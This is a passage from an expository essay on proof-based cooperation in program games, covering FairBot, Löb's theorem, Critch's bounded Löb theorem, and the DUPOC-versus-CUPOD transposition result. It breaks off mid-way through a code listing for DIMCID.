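# Formal and Informal Proof as the Standard for Reasoning Players in Game Theory

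## What a proof is, and why a player in a game might need one

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. Its models usually assume that the players reason well, but don't specify how they reason. One branch does specify this, by having players act on what they can prove about each other. Its best-known results require proofs in a fixed formal language that a machine could check, but neither people nor institutions reason in such a language. It is partly a mathematical and partly a philosophical question whether the results would also hold for players who argue as people do.

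The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets one more point by defecting, and the same holds for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each player gets 1 point, though both could have had 2 by cooperating.

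Now suppose that Alice does not want to exploit Bob. She will cooperate if she is sure that he will, and otherwise she will defect to avoid ending up with 0. This is a policy she has adopted, not one that follows from the payoffs alone, since defecting while Bob cooperates still gives her 3 instead of 2. Bob has adopted the same policy. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, describes a pair of players in this position and notes that if they could share their reasoning, cooperation might become an equilibrium even in a single play. But it is hard to see where the reasoning would start, because Alice can be sure of Bob only if she is sure that Bob is sure of her, and Bob's certainty depends in turn on hers, which is what she was trying to establish. The two policies are consistent with both players cooperating and with both defecting.

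Alice and Bob play the game only once, so a track record would not help Alice much, and Bob could break a promise without penalty. A proof that Bob will cooperate would be enough, if she could get one.

### Formal and informal proof

A formal system consists of a fixed language, axioms and inference rules, specified so that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. A formal proof is a derivation in such a system. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier sentences by one of the rules. An informal proof is an argument that convinces competent reasoners but doesn't have to be written in a system fixed in advance. Nearly all published mathematical proofs are informal.

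The statement that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short formal proof and a short informal one. In the informal proof, you can sort an even number of pebbles into pairs with none left over. If you combine two such collections, every pebble is still paired, so the total is even.

The formal version needs a definition first. Let "n is even" abbreviate "there is a k such that n = 2·k", and suppose that the axioms include the distributive law, x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z. The derivation then runs:

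1. m = 2·a (assumption: m is even)
2. n = 2·b (assumption: n is even)
3. m + n = 2·a + 2·b (from lines 1 and 2, putting equals for equals)
4. 2·(a + b) = 2·a + 2·b (the distributive law)
5. m + n = 2·(a + b) (from lines 3 and 4)
6. There is a k such that m + n = 2·k (from line 5, with a + b as k)

Checking this proof doesn't require knowing what a number is. The checker only has to confirm that each line has the form the cited rule allows. Peano Arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers and the one most of the game-theoretic work uses, does not include the distributive law among its axioms, so a proof there would have to derive the law first and would be longer than six lines.

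Because checking a proof is mechanical, searching for one can be mechanical too. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give their players a checker that takes an opponent's source code, a claim about that opponent and a candidate proof, and returns true or false. The players go through every text up to a certain length in alphabetical order and run the checker on each one. This is extremely slow, but it shows that a program can find proofs without any mathematical talent.

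According to the Standard View in the philosophy of mathematics, an informal proof is good if someone could turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, trace this view through several defenders. One of them, Jody Azzouni, holds that an informal proof works by indicating that a formal derivation exists, which would explain why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. Carré and colleagues describe the same idea from the reader's side. A mathematician accepts a proof when she is confident that, if pressed and given time, she could supply the missing detail down to the level of the machine, though she will probably never have to.

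DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, object that the view leaves unclear which formal proof the informal one is supposed to match. If any formal proof of the same theorem will do, then a bad argument for a true theorem passes. Their example is a faulty proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. Suppose that N is the largest prime, multiply together all the numbers up to N, and add one. The result is larger than N, and the faulty step is to infer that it is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. With N = 5, the result is 121, which is 11 times 11. Euclid's theorem has formal proofs, but they don't repair this argument.

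So the Standard View needs a formal proof that corresponds to the informal one, meaning that it states the same theorem and follows the same steps. Somebody has to judge whether it does. The six lines above arguably follow the argument about the pebbles, if one reads line 4 as the moment when the two collections come together, but no checker can confirm that reading. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in which every step checked but no number met the definition of "prime", so the theorem applied to nothing. They conclude that testing can build confidence in a correspondence, as it does in software, but can never make it deductively certain.

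This is a good objection to the Standard View as a theory of what makes a particular proof correct, but it does less damage to the view as a rule of thumb. Weatherall and Wolfson reject the view, yet they grant that accepted informal proofs can generally be formalised in some system. They deny that any one system could serve as the standard for all of them. For instance, Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano Arithmetic is consistent is respectable mathematics, and it uses a principle that goes beyond Peano Arithmetic. This is important for games because anyone modelling players who search for formal proofs has to specify the system at the outset, while human reasoners ordinarily reason without specifying one.

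### Statements about what is provable

Alice had to consider both what Bob would do and what he could establish about her. To reason about the second, a player needs a way to state that something is provable. Logicians write "p is provable" as □p. In the standard case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this means provable in Peano Arithmetic. Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number as its code, so that "some number is the code of a proof of p" becomes an ordinary statement of arithmetic. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes asserting from outside a system that it proves p from the sentence □p, which belongs to the system's own language and can appear as a line in one of its proofs.

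The box obeys three rules, the derivability conditions:

1. If the system proves p, it also proves □p. Given a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, checking that proof is a finite calculation, and the system can carry out finite calculations.
2. The system proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Take a proof that Bob's program cooperates if Alice's does, and a proof that Alice's does. Put them together, add one line, and the result is a proof that Bob's program cooperates.
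3. The system proves □p → □□p. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, there is also a proof that such a proof exists, namely a record of the checker's work on it.

Unlike condition 1, condition 3 is a theorem inside the system, and it holds for every p, including statements for which nobody has found a proof.

None of these rules guarantees that what is provable is true. If we add 0 = 1 to the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the checker still approves proofs and the box for the enlarged system still obeys its rules, but the system proves false statements. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Alice needs soundness to rely on a proof. If she finds a proof in a sound system that Bob's program cooperates, the program will cooperate when someone runs it. Soundness is the only property of the system that Critch and colleagues need to show that a program which cooperates only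 after finding such a proof is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

The reflection principle is a reasoner's claim about its own proofs that "if p is provable, then p", or □p → p. A mathematician uses a principle of this sort when she relies on a lemma she remembers proving years ago without rechecking the proof. Soundness is a property that a system has or lacks whether or not anyone can prove it, whereas □p → p is a sentence that the system itself may or may not be able to prove. Peano Arithmetic is sound, but by Löb's theorem it proves □p → p only for those p that it already proves. Löb's theorem is also why two programs that each wait for proof of the other's cooperation can both find it.

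### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave players like Alice their certainty without a proof. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. This is called a program game. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He had both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

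If Alice and Bob both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, the texts differ, Alice's program defects, and Bob gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. The exact-copy program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, and credit it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

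Comparing the two programs' texts avoids the regress because it does not require knowing what either program will do. If both programs instead ran their opponent's code to see what happens, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This condition is much narrower than "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", to which he suggests his construction gives a precise meaning. If Bob renames a variable, adds a blank line or writes the program in another language, the two programs defect against each other, although Bob's intentions have not changed. LaVictoire and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against one another. They also consider giving each program a list of acceptable partners, and find that this helps only where the programmers have foreseen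 each other's work. In effect, the exact-copy test requires players to agree on the text beforehand, which strangers have not done.

Alice wanted to know how Bob's program would behave, and checking whether its text matches her own program's is a poor way to find out. The alternative is a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates, which LaVictoire and colleagues call FairBot. FairBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, but the regress returns.

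### The players' proofs and the theorist's

In this literature, a player's proof is one that a program finds during the game and that changes what the program does, while a theorist's proof is one that a researcher publishes to establish what the players will do. The two can meet different standards. Tennenholtz's players prove nothing, but he shows in a short paragraph of ordinary prose that their programs are in equilibrium. Critch and colleagues study programs that accept only formal proofs, but they prove their theorems about those programs informally. Duclaux and colleagues use formal proofs for both. Their players search for proofs in a system that the researchers specify and assume to be sound, and the researchers checked their own theorems in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The Lean check protects readers against mistakes in the researchers' argument but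 does not affect how strict the players have to be.

The doubt about human reasoners concerns the players' proofs, and it involves three separate questions. The first is whether a proof inside the model must be a derivation in a named system or can be any argument that a competent player would find convincing. The second is which results survive if the model adopts the looser standard. The third is whether people meet either standard, which matters because theorists apply these models to people. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lists mutually conditional commitments between humans, and institutions with transparent workings, among the things that program games can represent. A result might survive the looser standard and still fail to describe such players. For example, Condition 3 requires that whoever can prove something can also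 prove that it is provable, but a committee may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a past decision.

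## Programs that cooperate when they find a formal proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot in a few lines. Below, C means cooperate, D means defect, and "opponent(FairBot) = C" means the opponent cooperates after reading FairBot's code.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
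    else:
        return D
```

FairBot's code can refer to itself because a program can contain a coded description of its own text. The "else" line is harder to implement, because a program that checked all possible proofs one by one would never finish if no proof existed, and so would never defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let FairBot consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether a statement is provable. No computer can run this version of FairBot, but it shows the logic without keeping track of proof lengths.

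FairBot's move is easy to determine against some opponents, because one can first work out what the opponent does and then ask whether Peano Arithmetic proves that it cooperates. CooperateBot ignores its input and always cooperates. Peano Arithmetic proves this, so FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot always defects. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so it doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects.

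That order is not available when the opponent is a second FairBot, because the second program's action depends on what is provable about the first. Barasz and colleagues note that two outcomes look consistent: either a proof of cooperation exists and both programs cooperate, or no proof exists and both defect. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, so both cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, let p be any sentence in its language, and let □p mean that p is provable in S. By Löb's theorem, if S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

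S cannot prove the reflection principle □p → p for every p unless it is inconsistent. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If S could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem S would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, whether or not it is true. As Levine points out, replacing p with a contradiction such as 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In that case □p → p amounts to the claim that S is consistent, and a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

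The proof needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, namely "if this sentence is provable, then p". The diagonal lemma, a standard result, supplies a ψ that S proves equivalent to □ψ → p. The derivation below is Critch's derivation for his bounded theorem, without the length limits. S proves every line, and the conditions are the three derivability conditions for the box.

1. □p → p (the hypothesis of the theorem)
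2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p) (the diagonal lemma)
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)) (condition 1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 2)
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → p) (condition 2, from line 3)
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p) (condition 2 again, from line 4)
6. □ψ → □□ψ (condition 3)
7. □ψ → □p (from lines 5 and 6)
8. □ψ → p (from lines 7 and 1)
9. ψ (from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2)
10. □ψ (condition 1, from line 9)
11. p (from lines 8 and 10)

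Lines 3 to 7 show that if ψ is provable, then so is p. Only line 8 uses the hypothesis, which turns "p is provable" into p. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2, so S proves ψ, and p follows. The derivation uses the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, but not the soundness of S.

Critch and colleagues admit that this may be unsatisfying, because ψ is hard to relate to anything the players do. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole and does not need ψ.

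### Two FairBots

Suppose two people independently write FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues give the following argument, each line of which is provable in Peano Arithmetic.

1. □B → A, and □A → B (from the code of the two programs)
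2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B) (conditions 1 and 2)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B) (from lines 1 and 2)
4. A and B (Löb's theorem, from line 3)

Line 1 restates the programs' rule that each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Line 2 holds because anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extend it to a proof of either one. Line 4 means that a proof of mutual cooperation exists, so both FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

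The same reasoning does not prove that both programs defect. For that, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that if mutual defection is provable, it happens. But a proof of defection doesn't make FairBot defect. FairBot defects only when there is no proof of cooperation, and getting from "defection is provable" to "cooperation is not provable" requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself.

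The two FairBots don't need to use the same formal system. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for both systems to include a common part in which the argument above can be carried out. The FairBots would still cooperate if one used Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other used Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, even though these two systems contradict each other.

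FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, although it could safely defect and get 3. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a mistake, since much of the world behaves like CooperateBot and people exploit it without hesitation. They give the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

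The extra proof has to come from a system stronger than Peano Arithmetic, so PrudentBot looks for it in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. The choice of proof system is therefore part of a player's design and limits what the player can prove about others.

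### A limit on the length of proofs

Critch limited the length of the proofs that FairBot considers so that a computer could in principle run the program. The journal version of this work is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). Critch and colleagues call the limited program DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    search all texts of at most k characters
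        for a proof that opponent(DUPOC(k)) = C
    if the search finds one:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The limit is on characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, so the search always ends and DUPOC(k) returns an answer.

Whether DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot depends on k. No proof about any program fits into 10 characters, so DUPOC(10) defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues estimate that a full proof of what a program as simple as CooperateBot does would take less than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, in any reasonable proof system. DUPOC(10⁹) therefore cooperates with CooperateBot.

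A less obvious result is that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself when k is large. Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do in this case, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

The derivation of Löb's theorem takes only eleven lines and avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence, ψ, that refers to itself. The most common argument for defection assumed that DUPOC(k) would have to prove that DUPOC(k) proves that DUPOC(k) proves, and so on, and that no such proof could fit into k characters. Another approach is to work up from smaller limits, as one might do with a repeated game, but this fails because DUPOC(k) looks for a proof about DUPOC(k), not about a program with a smaller limit. Others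 stop after observing that either answer would be consistent, but the program is deterministic and always halts, so it has only one answer. People who get stuck in any of these ways tend to conclude that there is no short proof and hence that the program defects, when they have shown only that they can't see a proof.

The poll was informal. Critch and colleagues report it in a footnote with rounded figures, and the participants talked to each other before answering, so their answers were not independent. It is still good evidence for the modest conclusion that the result is not obvious to people with relevant training. It also fits Critch's earlier report that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got the result wrong at first. He counted people as wrong if they predicted cooperation for a bad reason, such as that it would be better for both programs.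 The poll figure covers only predictions, so some of the 5% who answered correctly may have been right by luck.

The poll is weaker evidence of how people would play, because the participants were predicting a program's behaviour and had nothing at stake. Someone in Alice's position might fail to find the argument in five minutes but accept it as soon as Bob explained it.

### The bounded version of the theorem

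Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem covers a family of statements at once. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, for instance that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself. Let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k. Suppose S proves, for all k above some starting point, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. Then S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

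Critch and colleagues assume that S can express every computable function, can write the number k in roughly log k characters, and allows abbreviations inside proofs. Their fourth assumption is that there is a constant e such that, for any proof of n characters, another proof of at most e·n characters shows that the first is valid. This adds a limit on the length of the second proof to condition 3.

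The proof follows the eleven lines above while keeping track of proof lengths. Take f(k) = k, and let ψ(k) be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. By the fourth assumption, a further proof of at most e·√k characters confirms this.
2. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about (1 + e)·√k characters plus some multiple of log k, which for large k is less than k.
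3. By hypothesis, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k). So S has shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself.
4. Steps 1 to 3 work for all large k at once, so they make up a single general proof of some fixed length N. To turn it into a proof about one particular k, S has to write that number down. The result takes about 2N characters plus log k, and for large k this is less than √k.
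5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most √k characters, and p(k) follows.

A large limit helps because of step 4. The proof's length grows only with the number of digits in k, while the room for it grows with k. A trillion, for example, has 40 binary digits, and its square root is a million.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the program returns C, so p(k) is true. This implication is provable in S from the code, and it is the hypothesis the theorem requires. Hence S proves p(k) for every k above the threshold. For large enough k the proof also fits within the limit, so both copies find it and cooperate.

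The theorem establishes that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on N, e and other details of the system. Duclaux and colleagues, who prove the result for a specific system, don't compute it either. Levine poses this calculation as an open problem, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can require, given a k-symbol proof of its hypothesis. He suggests starting with a weak system and two explicit programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. In the meantime, a programmer who submits DUPOC(k) can't know whether k is large enough. If it is too small, the program will defect against its own copy, and nothing will indicate that a larger limit would have worked.

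### Which other programs cooperate

Critch proves that programs can cooperate this way without being copies of each other. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation no longer than k characters plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their values of k are large enough, even if those values differ. This removes the main defect of Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself and so fails to cooperate with a copy that has an extra blank line.

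Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC(k), a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. For large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with itself and with DUPOC(k), although it seems even less likely to cooperate than DUPOC. A proof that both programs cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove the implication, so the bounded theorem applies again, this time with f(k) = k/2 to leave room for those lines.

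The result also holds without certainty about the opponent's action. In a probabilistic variant, the program looks for a formal proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, where q is at least one half. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

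### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", is the mirror image of DUPOC(k).

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    search all texts of at most k characters
        for a proof that opponent(CUPOD(k)) = D
    if the search finds one:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, yet two copies of it defect against each other when k is large. When k is tiny, both cooperate because no proof fits within the limit. Let p(k) be the statement that CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k). If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and returns D, so p(k) is true. The bounded theorem then gives p(k) for every k above some threshold, by the same steps as for DUPOC.

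So Löb's theorem can lead to defection as well as cooperation. It makes a self-fulfilling statement come true, and whether that statement is about cooperating or defecting depends on which action the programmer chose to follow a proof. CUPOD's programmer chose defection, so when two CUPODs play each other, a longer search lowers each program's payoff from 2 to 1. The matchup of DUPOC(k) with CUPOD(k) is harder to analyse, because neither program's search sets up a self-fulfilling statement.

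### Why no opponent can exploit DUPOC

Critch and colleagues prove in a few words that DUPOC(k) is unexploitable:

1. If DUPOC(k) cooperates, its search has found a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.
2. The system is sound, so the opponent does cooperate.

This holds for every opponent and every k. It also explains why two DUPOCs are in equilibrium when k is large, with each player getting 2. If Bob submits some other program against Alice's DUPOC(k), either both programs cooperate and he gets 2, or Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. To get more than 2, he would need her program to cooperate while his defects, which never happens.

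Only line 2 depends on soundness, and there the researchers rely on it, not the program. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof and returns C if it finds one. It doesn't assert that its own proofs are true, and its axioms include no general reflection principle □p → p. The argument for self-cooperation does use one statement of that form, that if mutual cooperation is provable within the limit, it happens. This statement is provable in S because the program's code makes it cooperate when it finds the proof, so S doesn't need to assume its own soundness.

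Self-cooperation and unexploitability therefore depend on different properties of the system. The FairBot mentioned above whose axioms include the inconsistency of Peano Arithmetic cooperates with other FairBots, since Löb's theorem doesn't require soundness. But it can be exploited by a program that queries the oracle about whether Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1, cooperates if the answer is yes, and otherwise defects. Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so this program defects. The FairBot's axioms imply that the answer is yes, so it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates itself, and gets 0.

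A program that has just proved that its opponent cooperates could not take 3 points by defecting, because a program that defected at this point would have different code from the one that the opponent read, and the opponent's search would not have found a proof that it cooperates. Critch imagines the two programs running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Printing D seems better there because neither computer's output can affect the other's. Critch therefore takes the example as a challenge to causal decision theory, which judges an action by what the action itself brings about. In the game, Alice and Bob choose only the programs, and they cannot change their choice once the programs run.

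### What the formal system buys and what it costs

A fixed formal system makes the outcome definite. Any text of at most k characters either is or is not a proof in S, so any two of these programs have exactly one outcome against each other, even if nobody has worked it out. If the rule were instead "cooperate if you find a convincing argument", the outcome would depend on who judged the argument. A fixed system also lets a machine check the proofs. If Bob doubts that Alice's program has a good reason to cooperate, he can run the checker on the proof himself.

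The results also don't depend on a particular programming language. Tennenholtz invented a small language for his players, but Peano Arithmetic can represent every computable function, so it can describe programs in any language. Critch and colleagues therefore state their theorems for arbitrary programs, and a DUPOC in one language can cooperate with a DUPOC in another.

The most obvious drawback of searching for a proof is the time it takes, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The sample code of Critch and colleagues builds candidate proofs from Python's 100 printable characters, so there are about 10²⁰ candidates of 10 characters. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 3,000 years. Proofs of anything interesting are longer than 10 characters.

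Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works, but the programmers must find the proof beforehand and put it at the start of the search. The shortcut helps less the more the opponents' code may vary, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility. They conjecture that a DUPOC with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate with itself, but leave this as an open problem.

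The other drawback of DUPOC(k) is that it defects against opponents whose cooperation is hard to verify. It rewards only what Critch and colleagues call legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that its search can confirm within the limit. Suppose that Bob's program always cooperates, but its code is so tangled that the shortest proof of this takes more than k characters. DUPOC(k) finds no proof and defects, so it gets 3 points and Bob gets 0. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage of DUPOC because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand. That is reasonable if Bob can rewrite his program, but less so if he is playing in person, because DUPOC(k) then has no code to read and will defect however firmly he intends to cooperate.

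## What changed when the proof system was written out in full

Whether DUPOC(k) can confirm an opponent's cooperation within k characters depends on how long proofs are in its proof system. Critch and colleagues assumed only that the system extends Peano Arithmetic and keeps certain proofs short enough for the bounded Löb theorem. This was enough to work out what two DUPOCs do against each other, but not what DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) do, which they listed as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answered that question for one system, S, which they wrote out in full and designed so that cooperation and defection are interchangeable.

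### A system with interchangeable actions

S has the usual symbols of arithmetic (0, 1, +, · and <) and two extra constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection. Its axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic plus an action axiom:

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0)

The two actions are therefore the numbers 0 and 1, but the axiom doesn't determine which is which. The researchers read c_C as 0 and c_D as 1, and S is sound under that reading. All the axioms hold under the opposite reading too, so S can't prove that c_C = 0.

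S also includes a second copy of the action axiom with the two constants exchanged. This adds nothing logically, because it only reverses the order of the two halves, but it saves a few steps in some proofs. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

The assumptions that Critch and colleagues made for the bounded Löb theorem can be checked for S. S meets the assumptions about computable functions and short numerals because it includes Peano Arithmetic and writes numbers in binary. Duclaux and colleagues don't need the assumption about abbreviations. Critch and colleagues also assumed that an n-character proof can be checked by a proof of at most e·n characters. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial in n of degree 16.

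It still follows that two DUPOCs cooperate, but the derivation has to change. The proof of ψ(k) can no longer be limited to √k characters, because the sixteenth power of √k is k⁸, which is far more than k. A power of log k works as the limit instead, because its sixteenth power eventually falls below k. With a limit of (log k)², for example, this happens only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. That threshold comes from the method of proof, and two DUPOCs may well start to cooperate at a much smaller k.

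### DUPOC against CUPOD

DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it, while CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against it. Each search either succeeds or fails, so there are four cases.

| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | DUPOC plays | CUPOD plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | C | D |
| succeeds | fails | C | C |
| fails | succeeds | D | D |
| fails | fails | D | C |

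Soundness rules out the top row, since DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates even though CUPOD defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the bottom row is correct for large k. They considered a short argument that exchanging C and D in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, so by symmetry the two programs should take opposite actions, which would rule out the two middle rows.

Critch and colleagues rejected this argument because exchanging C and D doesn't change the proof checker. Both programs call the same checker, and its rules may treat statements about C differently from statements about D. Suppose a system codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1. Peano Arithmetic has different axioms for 0 and for 1, so the shortest proof that a program cooperates might be slightly longer than the shortest proof that its mirror image defects. If k fell between the two lengths, one search would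 succeed and the other would fail. They thought a solution would need some way to reason about one program's search running out when the other program can't prove that it does.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the symmetry exact. They call the exchange of the two actions transposition, and their argument goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D on every line. The rules of logic work the same way for both constants, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither, and each copy of the action axiom turns into the other. The result is therefore a proof of the exchanged conclusion, and it has exactly the same length.
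2. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Exchanging the actions everywhere, including in the code of the programs, gives "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". This is the statement that CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
3. By step 1, either both statements have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does, so the searches succeed or fail together.
4. They can't both succeed, because S is sound. So both fail, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

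Step 2 has a technical problem. A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a program only through a number that codes it, and exchanging c_C and c_D leaves an ordinary number unchanged. "DUPOC cooperates" would therefore become "DUPOC defects" rather than "CUPOD defects". Duclaux and colleagues solve this by putting the two constants into the programs' names. The names of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) contain the same number, the smaller of the two programs' codes, and differ only in the order of c_C and c_D, so exchanging the constants turns one name into the other.

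The outcome is (D, C) for every k, not only for large ones, because the argument depends only on which proofs are longer, not on estimates of their lengths. DUPOC gets 3 points and CUPOD 0. DUPOC fails to prove that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD fails to prove that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true and provable in S, but only with proofs of more than k symbols.

Transposition also gives other results with little extra work. For large k, two CUPODs must defect against each other because two DUPOCs cooperate, and showing this doesn't require applying Löb's theorem again. CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, has a mirror image called DIMDID. CIMCIC is unexploitable, so when the two meet, CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

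All of this depends on the design of S. If a mirrored proof were one symbol longer than the original, k could fall between the two lengths, and the middle rows of the table would be possible again. The action axiom must not fix which action is 0, both copies of it must be axioms, every symbol must count equally toward a proof's length, and the programs' names must contain the constants. The two programs must also search the same system with the same limit.

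Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for S and do not describe a system with a different outcome. They also do not show that S meets the 2022 assumptions exactly, since their limit on the length of checking proofs is weaker. The open problem may not have a single answer in its original form, because the outcome could depend on a detail it leaves unspecified. For two DUPOCs, such details affect only how large k has to be, but here they could change what the programs do.

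This makes the result hard to apply to people. When a company with a DUPOC-like policy deals with one that has a CUPOD-like policy, evidence of cooperation may not be exactly as hard to obtain as evidence of defection. A single leaked memo might prove that a company intends to break an agreement, while proving that it will keep the agreement could take a long audit. Without the symmetry, soundness still rules out the top row of the table, but any of the other three rows could occur.

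### An easy example with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues knew that DUPOC against CUPOD was a hard problem. They also made a mistake in an example they labelled "easy", which concerns DIMCID(k) ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection"). They introduced DIMCID(k) as a way to defect first against an opponent that would exploit you.

```
DIMCID(k)(opponent):
    search all texts of at most k characters
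        for a proof that if DIMCID(k)(opponent) = C,
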